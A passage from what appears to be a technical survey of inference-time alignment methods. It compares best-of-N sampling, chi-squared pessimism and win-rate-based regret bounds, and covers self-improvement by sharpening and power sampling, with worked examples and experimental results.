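| Mistral 7B | +4.2 | −12.1 | +53.2 | +63.7 |

With OASST, best-of-8192 is worse than a single draw for all four models, while the pessimistic algorithm matches or beats a single draw. With ArmoRM, the two methods are within error of each other for three models, and best-of-N is clearly better for Mistral 7B. Across all 44 combinations of task, base model and reward model in the paper's tables, the pessimistic algorithm has the higher average in 28, best-of-N has the higher average in 15, and they tie in one. Many of the differences are not statistically significant.

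As Huang and colleagues increased N, the accuracy of best-of-N with OASST on GSM8K rose and then fell, while its proxy reward kept rising. With a tuned β, the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism kept rising or leveled off, and its proxy reward eventually stopped increasing. For some combinations of task and reward model, though, the accuracy of best-of-N did not fall either. A small trial on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges open-ended answers, was too noisy to show which method was better.

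The 28 wins overstate the pessimistic algorithm's advantage, because the paper reports the best β for each combination but fixes best-of-N at 8192 draws. This is a fair test of what happens when someone draws many samples without tuning N, but it doesn't help a developer who can tune N choose between the methods. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N did about equally well, which Huang and colleagues attribute to answers being marked either right or wrong.

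That explanation accounts for the ties but not for the result with Mistral 7B and ArmoRM. Huang and colleagues note elsewhere that their algorithm may be overly conservative when a reward model already scores responses too low. The range of β probably also contributed. At a small enough β, only the top-scoring draw has any weight, and the fallback returns the same draw if step 4 rejects it, so the algorithm is identical to best-of-N. A wide enough search over β should therefore have found a value that did at least as well as best-of-N, and the ten-point gap suggests that their search did not reach small enough values.

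### Is β any easier to choose than N?

The best β is ε/√C, but developers seldom know ε or C. Huang and colleagues reply that best-of-N has the same difficulty, and that even if developers knew both values, it would still fall short of the regret limit on some problems.

The bound is fairly insensitive to errors in β. If β is three times too large or too small, the bound for the exact policy rises from 2·√(C·ε²) to about 2.7·√(C·ε²), and a tenfold error raises it to about 6·√(C·ε²). In tests with Mistral 7B, a range of β values reduced the decline at large N, but eliminating it usually required tuning β. A developer with enough labeled examples to tune β could use them to tune N instead. Because best-of-N is simpler and uses fewer draws, tuning β makes the most sense when the right N varies a lot between prompts or when nobody can check the answers at large N.

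Softer selection rules have the same tuning problem. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) found that no single setting of soft best-of-N was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error.

Adam Block, one of the algorithm's inventors, has also criticized it. Sriraman and Block interpret the 2025 results as showing that tuned best-of-N mostly did better, in either accuracy or the number of samples it needed. They also call the chi-squared divergence an ad hoc choice that follows from using squared reward error, and they show that the method can fail when win rate is the goal. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) call the method overly conservative because it penalizes unusual responses whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Their method, caution, lowers the scores only of responses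 that look unfamiliar to the reward model. Their main experiments compare caution with ordinary best-of-N, so they do not measure its gain over a chi-squared penalty.

### A partial replication

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) comes closest to an independent test. Hsu and colleagues used the same four reward models on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, with three of the same base models and N up to 1024. They also tested on AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 open-ended prompts, using a separate reward model trained on human preferences in place of the true reward. Best-of-N again declined at large N in many combinations, while the pessimistic method again did not. But the pessimistic method's accuracy and proxy reward leveled off early, so it missed gains that best-of-N achieved when the reward model was reliable.

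The early leveling-off may be partly due to their implementation. Their paper gives the weight as 1 + r̂/β, without the threshold λ that the original algorithm solves for. In the example with five scores and β = 0.2, sampling with that formula returns the top response 30% of the time instead of 53%, and the worst one 11% of the time instead of never. Lowering β hardly helps, because the weights then become proportional to the scores, and the top response's share never exceeds 33%. If the experiments used this formula, they tested a much more cautious rule than InferenceTimePessimism.

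Hsu and colleagues propose a family of divergences with a parameter that runs from 1, which gives the KL penalty, to 2, which gives the chi-squared penalty. For each prompt, their method sets the parameter from the highest scores in the sample. The parameter moves toward 2 if many responses score close to the maximum, and toward 1 if high scores are rare.

In theory, the chi-squared penalty has its largest advantage when C∞ is much larger than C. AlpacaFarm's graded rewards are closer to this case than right-or-wrong marking is. However, no published experiment seems to have run the original algorithm, with its threshold, on a large task of this kind.

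## The case that tuned best-of-N is optimal for win rate

Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor if we judge it by win rate and measure the reward model's error by how often it misorders two responses. Sriraman and Block proved this in March 2026 and presented it at that year's Conference on Learning Theory. The earlier result that best-of-N is suboptimal remains true, because it concerns expected true reward and squared error. Too large an N causes reward hacking, and Sriraman and Block propose a simple variant that prevents it.

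### Why judge by comparisons

The target is now the win rate against the base model under the true reward. Win-rate regret is the comparator's win rate minus the policy's.

Sriraman and Block target win rate because evaluators of open-ended tasks usually ask a person or a strong language model which of two responses is better. Developers train reward models on the same kind of data, from which the order of two responses is much easier to learn than the gap between them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 5 means the better response wins 99.3% of the time, and a gap of 6 means 99.8%. Distinguishing these two gaps takes on the order of a thousand comparisons, and the number needed grows exponentially with the size of the gap.

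The way developers collect comparisons can also set the scale of the learned reward. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study reward models trained on pairs in which the preferred response is the best of N draws. If the rejected response is an independent draw, the judge makes no mistakes, and data are unlimited, then the learned reward is log(π_N(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. This reward ranks every pair correctly, but its scale depends on N. When draws never repeat, it equals (N−1)·log u plus a constant, where u is the response's quantile. Data collected with N = 5 therefore produce score gaps four times as large as data collected with N = 2, even though the true rewards are the same.

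### Pairwise error

In the Ramaphosa example, the proxy rewards were 0, 0.5 and 1, the true rewards were 0, 1 and 1, and the squared error was 0.075. Halving every proxy reward raises the squared error to 0.194, but best-of-4 still returns the same responses with the same probabilities.

Sriraman and Block use an error measure that ignores such changes. For a reward r, let φ_r(y, y′) be 1 if r(y) is greater than r(y′), 1/2 if they are equal, and 0 otherwise. The pairwise error is

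ε_pw = E[|φ_r̂(y, y′) − φ_r*(y, y′)|],

where y and y′ are independent draws from the base model. A reversed pair counts as 1, and a pair that is tied under only one of the two rewards counts as 1/2. In the example, the rewards disagree only about the two answers that name Ramaphosa, which have equal true rewards but different proxy rewards. Two draws form that pair with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06, so ε_pw is 0.03, both before and after the halving.

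Either error measure can be small when the other is not. Rescaling can make the squared error huge while ε_pw stays at 0. For the other direction, suppose half the responses are excellent and the rest are nearly worthless, with true rewards spread between 0 and 0.005. A reward model that randomly adds or subtracts 0.01 has a squared error of only 0.0001, but its ε_pw is at least 1/16 because the noise scrambles the order of the nearly worthless responses.

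### The E_M-divergence

To measure how far the comparator is from the base model, Sriraman and Block use the E_M-divergence,

E_M(π* ‖ π_ref) = E_π_ref[max(0, π*(y)/π_ref(y) − M)].

This is the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the base model's, and the cap in the earlier regret proof removed it. Any policy that multiplies base probabilities by at most M is at least this far from the comparator in total variation.

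The coverage profile is the probability that a response from the comparator has a ratio π*/π_ref of at least M. The E_M-divergence equals the coverage profile minus M times the base model's probability of such responses, so it is never larger than the coverage profile. For the comparator in the Ramaphosa example, the ratios are 0, 1.67 and 5. At M = 2, the coverage profile is 0.5 and E_M is 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3. At M = 5, the coverage profile is still 0.5, but E_M is 0.

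E_M is zero whenever M is at least C∞. It is also at most C/(4M), because x − M never exceeds x²/(4M). A bound in terms of E_M therefore implies bounds in terms of C∞ and C.

### The bound for best-of-N

Sriraman and Block's proof gives, for every N and every M ≥ 1,

win-rate regret ≤ E_M(π* ‖ π_ref) + (M + N)·ε_pw + ½·exp(−N/M).

The proof caps and imitates the comparator, like the one for expected reward, but counts the losses in win rate:

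1. Cap the comparator at M times the base probabilities. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so this lowers the comparator's win rate by at most E_M.
2. Judge the capped comparator by the proxy reward instead of the true reward. It makes no response more than M times likelier than the base model does, so its win rate changes by at most M·ε_pw.
3. Imitate the capped comparator with N draws, which costs at most ½·exp(−N/M). As before, best-of-N does at least as well as the imitation by the proxy reward.
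4. Judge best-of-N by the true reward. By the N-fold limit, its win rate changes by at most N·ε_pw.

Setting M to N/log(1/ε_pw) makes the exponential term negligible. Reward errors then add about N·ε_pw to the regret bound, instead of the √(N·ε²) in the bound for expected reward. If we know only C, the best N gives a regret of order √(C·ε_pw), up to a logarithmic factor.

For example, suppose a coding model writes a correct program 5% of the time. The proxy is a set of tests that passes every correct program and also some incorrect ones, which make up 0.1% of all draws. The comparator returns only correct programs, each 20 times as often as the base model does, so E_M is 0 at M = 20. These false passes make ε_pw about 0.001. With N = 64, the bound is 84 × 0.001 + ½·exp(−3.2), or about 0.10.

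The actual regret is smaller. Best-of-64, choosing at random among the programs that pass, returns a correct one 94.6% of the time. Its win rate is 0.948 and the comparator's is 0.975, so the regret is 0.027.

### Why no algorithm can guarantee much less

For the lower bound, Sriraman and Block consider a reward model that gives every response the same score. They assume that no single response has positive probability, an idealization of long responses. Then, for any algorithm, there is a set of responses with total base probability 0.01 that the algorithm returns at most 2% of the time. Suppose that these responses are right and all others are wrong. The pairwise error is below 0.01, because two draws from the base model are usually both wrong.

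A comparator that makes the right responses 20 times as likely returns a right response 20% of the time. With right-or-wrong rewards, win-rate regret is half the difference in accuracy, so the algorithm's regret is at least ½ × (0.20 − 0.02) = 0.09. For this comparator and ε = 0.01, the minimum of M·ε + E_M over M is 0.20. In general, for any such base model, any algorithm and any ε below 1/2, there is a problem with pairwise error at most ε on which the regret is at least one-sixth of this minimum. The upper bound on best-of-N's regret matches this lower bound up to a logarithmic factor.

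Best-of-N also needs about as few draws as possible. Suppose that 1% of responses are correct and the reward model is perfect. Any method that returns one of its draws needs at least 230 draws to bring the regret against an always-correct comparator down to 0.05, and best-of-230 achieves this. More generally, if E_M is 0, reaching a small regret can require on the order of M times a logarithm of the target regret draws.

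### Coverage matters less when scores never tie

In these hard problems, many responses have the same score. For open-ended tasks, a reward model rarely gives two long responses exactly equal scores, and step 4 then leads to a simpler bound that the paper does not state. Without ties, best-of-N reaches the maximum proxy win rate of N/(N+1) given by Beirami and colleagues, and its true win rate is at most N·ε_pw lower. No comparator has a win rate above 1, so

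win-rate regret ≤ 1/(N+1) + N·ε_pw

for every comparator, even one that the base model covers very badly. With N close to 1/√ε_pw, this is about 2√ε_pw. Coverage drops out because a response at the base model's 99th percentile already wins 99% of its comparisons. Win rate hardly rewards finding anything better.

Pairwise error is a poor measure when the true reward only marks answers right or wrong but the reward model gives finely graded scores. Every pair of two right answers or two wrong answers then counts as half an error. At least half of all pairs are like this, so ε_pw is at least 1/4 and the bounds are useless, even if the reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one. Learned reward models usually give such graded scores to math answers, so the theorem does not explain best-of-N's success there.

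### A variant that does not degrade as N grows

E_M-regularized best-of-N needs no estimate of a threshold and no rejection sampling:

1. Draw N responses and rank them by proxy reward, breaking ties at random.
2. Keep the top N/M of them, rounding up.
3. Return one of these at random.

The procedure approximates the policy that maximizes expected proxy reward minus R_max times the E_M-divergence, where R_max is the largest possible reward. Each unit of probability moved above the cap of M adds R_max to the penalty and at most R_max to the expected reward, so some optimal policy stays within the cap. The best policy within the cap is the base model restricted to its top 1/M of responses.

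With many draws, this gives nearly the same policy as resampling until a response reaches a threshold, but the sample itself sets the threshold.

Consider again the worthless response that the base model gives once in a thousand draws and the reward model ranks first. Suppose that the reward model orders all other responses correctly and that they never tie, so ε_pw is about 0.002. The table gives the true win rates of best-of-N and of the variant with M = 20.

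| N | Best-of-N | E_M-regularized, M = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.797 | 0.797 |
| 20 | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| 100 | 0.896 | 0.951 |
| 1000 | 0.368 | 0.956 |

The variant never multiplies a response's probability by more than M, so it returns the worthless response at most 2% of the time, however large N is. Increasing N only makes the estimate of the top 1/M of responses more precise. Apart from constants, Sriraman and Block's regret bound is E_M + M·ε_pw + 1/N.

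The win rate can still dip slightly as N grows. With M = 20 and a perfect reward model, going from 20 to 21 draws lowers the win rate from 0.952 to 0.932, because the method chooses at random between the top two responses. Setting N to a multiple of M avoids this. A developer also has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice when stable performance at large N is not needed.

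### A problem where chi-squared regularization does much worse

Sriraman and Block also construct problems on which chi-squared regularization, the basis of InferenceTimePessimism, has arbitrarily many times the regret of their variant. Here is one of them:

| Response | Base model | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Best | 0.0499 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Overrated | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 |

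With M = 20 and many draws, the variant chooses between the best and overrated responses in proportion to their base probabilities. It returns the overrated one 0.2% of the time, for a win-rate regret of about 0.002 against a comparator that always returns the best response. Under the chi-squared penalty, a response's weight rises with its score, and the overrated response scores 20 times as high as the best one. Even with the best β, the chi-squared policy returns the overrated response 3.9% of the time, for a regret of 0.038, about 19 times as large. Best-of-N has its lowest regret, 0.012, at about 110 draws. Lowering the best response's proxy reward and making the overrated response rarer can raise the factor of 19 without limit.

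This example is more about the scale of the scores than about win rate. The chi-squared policy's regret is also 19 times as large when we measure it by expected true reward. The mean squared error of 0.28 is too large for the method's own guarantee to be useful.

If we replace each proxy reward with its quantile among the base model's responses, the chi-squared policy's best regret is also about 0.002. This works in general, because win rate equals expected reward when a response's true reward is defined as its true quantile, with ties counted as half. The mean squared error of the proxy quantiles is at most ε_pw, so the earlier argument for the exact chi-squared policy bounds its win-rate regret by 2√(C·ε_pw). The example is therefore a reason to avoid raw scores, but not necessarily the chi-squared penalty.

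### Win rate against another model

Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval compare responses with those of a fixed, strong model instead of those of the base model. Sriraman and Block extend their bounds to this case, assuming that the opponent gives no response more than L times its probability under the base model. The reward-error term for best-of-N is then of order L·N·ε_pw. For the variant, E_M and M·ε_pw are both multiplied by L, and the 1/N term becomes √(M/N). L can be enormous for long responses, for the same reason that C∞ can.

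Coverage also matters again, even without ties. If the opponent's answers are always in the base model's top 0.1%, best-of-100 with a perfect reward model beats it only about 5% of the time, compared with 99% against the base model itself.

### Preferences that no ranking can represent

Sriraman and Block's paper has no experiments. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) tests methods based on comparisons, but drops the assumption that a single reward ranks all responses. Suppose three people rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever answer best-of-N returns, two of the three people prefer the same alternative to it. Choosing among the three answers at random wins half the time against each.

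Hosseini and colleagues' method, Best-of-Nash, draws N responses, estimates the preference for every pair, and computes the mixture that no other mixture of the same responses can beat more than half the time. A second method approximates this mixture with repeated small updates. They found that both methods did substantially better than the base model on three preference datasets. Both methods also matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model on TL;DR, a summarization dataset.

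Their theory is less practical. Regret measures how decisively the best opponent can beat the policy. They bound it by 3ε·C_uni, where ε is the root mean squared error of the estimated preference probabilities, and prove a lower bound that matches up to constants. But C_uni is the largest coverage coefficient of any policy, or one divided by the base probability of the least likely response. The guarantee also needs more than C_uni draws, which is impossible for long responses.

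### Win rate or expected reward?

The two sets of theorems use different targets and error measures, but they agree when the true and proxy rewards are both binary (right or wrong). In that case, win-rate regret is exactly half of expected-reward regret. Also, ε_pw is at most ε², and the two are nearly equal when errors are rare. Both analyses then give tuned best-of-N a regret of order √(C·ε²), up to a logarithm.

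With graded rewards, expected-reward regret and win-rate regret can differ widely. In the earlier problem where best-of-1000 often returned a response with true reward 0.684 instead of 1, its expected-reward regret was 0.12. Its win-rate regret is only 0.02, because the overrated response still beats 90% of the base model's draws. Problems like this one cause the ε^(2/3) rate for best-of-N, but they affect win rate much less.

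A small pairwise error also does not guarantee a small loss of expected reward. Sriraman and Block construct problems in which many responses share the top proxy reward but a few of them are worthless. An algorithm cannot tell which ones are worthless, so it sometimes returns one. Raising the true reward of the others makes the expected loss arbitrarily large without changing ε_pw.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a weaker guarantee still holds. Best-of-N can do worse than the imitation of the capped comparator only if the reward model wrongly ranks another draw at least as high as the imitation's response. This happens with probability at most of order M·N·ε_pw, which is M times the reward-error term for win rate.

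The best reason to use win rate is that people can measure it. Expected true reward needs a numerical scale, which is hard to infer from comparisons. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), a paper on private versions of best-of-N, points out that best-of-N can have high regret even with a win rate of N/(N+1). This objection does not apply to Sriraman and Block's theorem, because that win rate is measured with the proxy reward and the theorem uses the true reward.

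The best reason to use expected reward is that some differences between responses matter much more than others. Hsu and colleagues, whose paper appeared the same month, keep expected reward as their target. Huang and colleagues also apply it to proof checkers and unit tests, which give a meaningful score without comparing responses.

Suppose a medical assistant's ordinary answers have a true reward equal to their quantile, while a rare, dangerous answer has a true reward of −100. One policy answers at the 0.99 quantile but gives the dangerous answer 1% of the time. Another always answers at the 0.9 quantile. The first policy has a higher win rate (about 0.98 versus 0.9) but a much lower expected reward (about −0.02 versus 0.9), because a dangerous answer loses only one comparison, the same as an answer slightly worse than its opponent. For such a system, guaranteeing a high win rate is not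 enough, even if nobody knows whether the right penalty is −100 or −1000.

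## The case for self-improvement by sharpening

Sharpening replaces the reward model used so far, which was trained on outside judgments, with the base model's scores of its own responses, called self-rewards. In their 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues proved that training on self-rewarded responses can teach a model to give its own likeliest response to most prompts. The number of samples needed depends on how often the base model already gives that response. This training improves the answers if likely responses are good ones, as they are on many math and coding tasks, but there are clear exceptions. Long training on self-rewards also often ends in collapse.

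### How a model can learn from itself

A model that trains on its own samples gets no new information from outside. By the data-processing inequality, processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about anything else. So it was puzzling that several groups had improved language models by training them on the models' own output.

Huang and colleagues argue that the improvement is computational. Scoring a response is easy, but finding the most likely one can be intractable, so a model can score good responses highly but seldom generate them. Sharpening does the search during training, so that a single sample is enough afterwards.

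Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, is a low-compute way to look for the most probable sequence, but it can fail even when sequences are only two tokens long. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A has two equally likely continuations and B has only one. The two sequences starting with A then have probability 0.3 each, and the one starting with B has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding picks A first, so it returns a sequence with probability 0.3.

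Greedy decoding always finds a sequence whose probability is above 1/2. The sequence's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so each of those is also above 1/2. Each token is therefore the most probable choice at its step, and greedy decoding selects it. Training then only needs to raise the probability of the base model's likeliest response above 1/2. Huang and colleagues call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives that response with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts, so any δ below 1/2 is enough for greedy decoding to return it on those prompts.

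### The optimum is a power of the base model

With the self-reward log π_ref(y), the tilted policy takes a simple form:

π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(log π_ref(y)/β) = π_ref(y)^α, where α = 1 + 1/β.

This is the power distribution. A weaker KL penalty means a higher power, and as β goes to zero, all the probability moves to the most likely response.

Developers already sharpen models by lowering the temperature, which raises each next-token probability to a power and rescales. Doing this token by token gives a different result from raising the probability of the whole sequence to the same power. The table shows both for the two-token example with α = 4, which corresponds to a temperature of 1/4.

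| Sequence | Base model | Low temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first continuation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| A, second continuation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

Lowering the temperature makes the likeliest sequence rarer, because it sharpens the 0.6 to 0.4 split at the first token without accounting for what follows. The power distribution raises that sequence's probability above 1/2, which is high enough for greedy decoding to find it. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) uses the same 0.6 to 0.4 split for a choice between guessing an answer and planning a calculation. Guessing is the likelier first step, but the power distribution gives planning the higher probability.

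*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) gives an exact formula for the difference. Let H_A and H_B be the Rényi entropies of order α of the text that follows tokens A and B. Rényi entropy measures how widely probability is spread, and equals log k for k equally likely continuations. Compared with low temperature, the power distribution divides the odds of A against B by exp((α−1)·(H_A − H_B)). In the example, H_A is log 2 and H_B is 0, so the odds fall by a factor of 8, from about 5.1 to 0.63. Computing these entropies requires information about all possible continuations, so no rule that uses only the next token's probabilities can reproduce the power distribution in general.

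### Fine-tuning on winners, or reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues analyze two ways to build sharpening into a model. The first distills best-of-N, as BOND and BoNBoN do, but scores responses with a self-reward. It draws N responses from the base model for each of n prompts, then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

The second route is reinforcement learning on the self-reward minus β times KL divergence. Huang and colleagues use a variant of DPO that needs only two responses per prompt, y and y′. It trains the new model π so that

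β · [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))]

is as close as possible, in squared error, to log π_ref(y) − log π_ref(y′). If the two are equal for every pair, π is exactly the power distribution.

### The number of draws depends on coverage

Write y*(x) for the likeliest response to prompt x. The coverage measure for sharpening is

C_cov = E[1/π_ref(y*(x))],

averaged over prompts. For a single prompt, this is the coverage coefficient of a comparator that always gives the likeliest response. If that response has probability 0.05 on every prompt, C_cov is 20, and 50 draws include it 92% of the time. If its probability is 0.001, C_cov is 1,000, and 50 draws include it only 5% of the time.

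Best-of-N selects the most likely response whenever it is among the draws, because the score is exactly the quantity to be maximized. A larger N can still reduce the true reward, but only if likely responses are bad.

The lower bound applies to any algorithm that just draws responses and reads their probabilities. Let |Π| be the number of different models that training could produce, so that log |Π| measures how much there is to learn. For any C, there are problems with C_cov of order C on which raising the likeliest response above 1/2, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, takes at least about

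C · log |Π| / ε²

draws in total, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Fine-tuning on best-of-N winners nearly achieves this. The proof combines three facts:

1. Since C_cov is the average of 1/π_ref(y*), Markov's inequality implies that this quantity exceeds C_cov/ε on at most a fraction ε of prompts.
2. On the other prompts, N = (C_cov/ε) · log(2/δ) draws all miss the likeliest response with probability at most δ/2.
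3. Fine-tuning on about log |Π|/(δε) winners reproduces the best-of-N policy closely enough.

The number of prompts times the number of draws per prompt is C_cov · log |Π| · log(1/δ)/(δε²), up to constants. For a fixed δ, this matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. The proof assumes that the model being trained can represent the best-of-N policy, which may not be true of a real network.

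One factor of 1/ε comes from using the same N for easy and hard prompts. Adapting N to each prompt removes this factor. If the most probable response drawn so far has probability p, then the model's most probable response has probability at least p, so log(1/δ)/p draws are enough to find it with probability 1 − δ. The algorithm can therefore stop early on easy prompts.

Reinforcement learning also needs a margin condition, which requires the most likely response to be at least 1 + γ times as probable as any other, for some γ > 0. Best-of-N always picks the most likely response in the sample, however small its lead. The power distribution only raises the ratio between two responses' probabilities to a power. If the most likely response is 1% more probable than the runner-up, making it 100 times as probable takes a power of about 463. The bound in the DPO variant's guarantee therefore grows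 with 1/γ². The guarantee also replaces C_cov with a bound on the coverage coefficients of all the models that training could produce, which is at least as large as C_cov.

### Exploration in place of coverage

C_cov can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Suppose a response consists of 100 independent choices between two tokens, and the base model picks the likelier token with probability 0.6 each time. The likeliest response then has probability 0.6¹⁰⁰, and best-of-N would need about 10²² draws to find it.

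But this model has only 100 unknown numbers. The log-probability of a response is a sum of one term per choice, so 101 suitable responses and their log-probabilities determine every term, and with them the likeliest response. (Greedy decoding would also succeed here, but only because the choices are independent.)

Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this using XPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm with an exploration bonus. XPO samples responses from the model as it trains, so it can reach responses the base model would almost never produce. Its guarantee replaces C_cov with the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which measures how hard it is to predict a response's reward from the rewards of earlier ones. For models whose log-probabilities are linear in d known features, up to normalization, this coefficient is about d, while C_cov can be exponential in d.

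XPO avoids the lower bound by exploiting this structure, and it is also allowed to look up the base model's probability for any response, including those it has not sampled. The theorem bounds only the number of samples and assumes that each training step finds the exact optimum, so it does not show that the underlying search is easy. The theorem also still requires the margin condition, and nobody has a useful estimate of the coefficient for a large language model.

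### The 2024 experiments

Huang and colleagues tested seven models, including four from Microsoft's Phi family, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The tasks were GSM8K, MATH, ProntoQA's logic puzzles and three science subjects from MMLU. For each question, they drew 50 responses and returned the one with the highest log-probability.

Best-of-50 was more accurate than a single ordinary draw for every combination of model and task. It did not always beat greedy decoding, a harder baseline, but it did so on at least one task for every model and with at least one model on every task. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 draws.

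The failures had two causes. Some models, such as Llama 3.2 3B, were too weak on a task for their log-probabilities to be a useful guide. In other cases, such as GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, selection favored short responses, which score higher because fewer token probabilities are multiplied together, but which leave out the reasoning that leads to a correct answer. Dividing the log-probability by response length, or choosing the most common final answer, generally gave larger gains.

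Fine-tuning on the selected responses also improved accuracy. Relative to its own greedy decoding, Phi-3.5-Mini improved by 19% on MATH, 12% on ProntoQA and 2% on GSM8K. A 19% gain would take a model from 40% accuracy to about 48%. Mistral 7B gained 9% on MATH, with an uncertainty of almost 6 percentage points. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose combinations of model and dataset that had done well with best-of-50 and reported the best checkpoint from each training run.

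The theorems only partly explain these gains. For Alibaba's math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Tomihari and Sato measured an average log-probability of −0.036 per token for the most likely of four low-temperature answers to competition problems. A 600-token answer at that average has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so 50 draws would almost never include it. On long problems, best-of-50 returns the most likely of the responses it drew, but a far more likely one may exist. Huang and colleagues have a version of their theorems for responses that are nearly as probable as the most likely one. This version needs much weaker coverage and fits this case better.

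### Sampling from the power distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, try to draw from the power distribution directly, without training. They use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly proposes changes to a draft and accepts or rejects each one:

1. Extend the draft by a block of 192 tokens, using low-temperature sampling.
2. Pick a random position and rewrite everything after it.
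3. Accept the rewrite with probability min(1, R). R is the new draft's probability to the power α divided by the old draft's, multiplied by a correction for how likely each draft was to be proposed from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next block.

With enough repetitions, the drafts would follow the power distribution exactly. The acceptance rule uses only ratios, so the unknown normalizing constant cancels.

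The table gives accuracy in percent with α = 4, which worked best. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA asks graduate-level science questions. The last column is for models trained by reinforcement learning on math problems with checked answers.

| Model and task | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
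| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling comes close to reinforcement learning on math and beats it on programming. The comparison is less impressive for Phi, because reinforcement learning barely helped that model on math and made its programming worse. Low temperature alone provides 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains on MATH500. The other 6 require the full method, which Karan and Du estimate generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

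Later papers try to reduce this computation. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, observe that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few points where the next token is very uncertain, so they concentrate the rewriting there. Tomihari and Sato move the computation into training by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on power samples collected for 500 math problems. With ordinary sampling, the model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 50.8% to 64.3%. With low-temperature sampling, the trained model reached 72.2%, slightly above the 71.4% that power sampling achieved with the original model.

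Best-of-N did even better in the same experiment. It sampled four low-temperature answers from the original model, picked the one with the highest average log-probability per token, and scored 75.6% with less than half the estimated computation of power sampling.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that selection explains most of power sampling's success. They found that existing samplers do not reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. One faster method, Power-SMC, keeps a population of drafts and copies the promising ones. In a run with 64 drafts, the final drafts shared only six beginnings. A simpler rule, which kept the 4 most likely of 16 drafts every 64 tokens and copied them, scored 70.0% on MATH500 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC. But on GPQA, the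 simpler rule did worse than low-temperature sampling for all three models tested.

Talwar and colleagues also fine-tuned models to match the power distribution more closely. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, this gave the best results of any method, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. The gain for Phi-3.5-mini was small. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed to very short answers, so they could not report a score for it. Short texts have high probability, so this model's most likely responses were not useful, and the approximate samplers had avoided them only because they were inaccurate.

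### Are likely responses good ones?

The power distribution gives an exact condition for sharpening to help. Tomihari and Sato prove that the average true reward changes with α at the rate

d/dα E[r*] = Cov(r*, log π_ref),

where the average and the covariance are both taken under the power distribution with exponent α. The proof is short. The derivative of a response's probability is that probability times the amount by which its log-probability exceeds the average. Multiplying by the true reward and summing over responses gives the covariance. So a small increase in α helps on a prompt exactly when better responses tend to be likelier.

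In the Ramaphosa example, the covariance is negative because the most likely answer is wrong. The base model is right 40% of the time. Squaring its probabilities lowers this to 22%, and raising them to the fourth power lowers it to 6%.

The evidence is mostly favorable for tasks with checkable answers. In every combination that Huang and colleagues examined, correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. The self-reward is useful only because of what the model learned in training. In a control that Tomihari and Sato ran on a network with random weights, power sampling raised the average log-probability per token from −13.4 to −12.4, but accuracy remained at zero.

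There is less evidence on open-ended tasks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Karan and Du found that power sampling did better than ordinary sampling for all three models, but low-temperature sampling did slightly better than power sampling for Phi-3.5-mini.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found clear exceptions in a more recent test, *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. They drew eight responses per problem from three newer models and weighted each response by the cube of its probability, which imitates the power distribution with α = 4. If two responses differ by 2 nats in log-probability, their weights differ by a factor of about 400, so this method often amounts to choosing the likeliest of the eight. It beat a single draw in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. With Nvidia's Nemotron 4B, it did worse than a single draw on olympiad mathematics (15.7% versus 21.5%) and physics (16.9% versus 18.9%).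 The weights did not correct for length, so a preference for short answers may partly explain these results.

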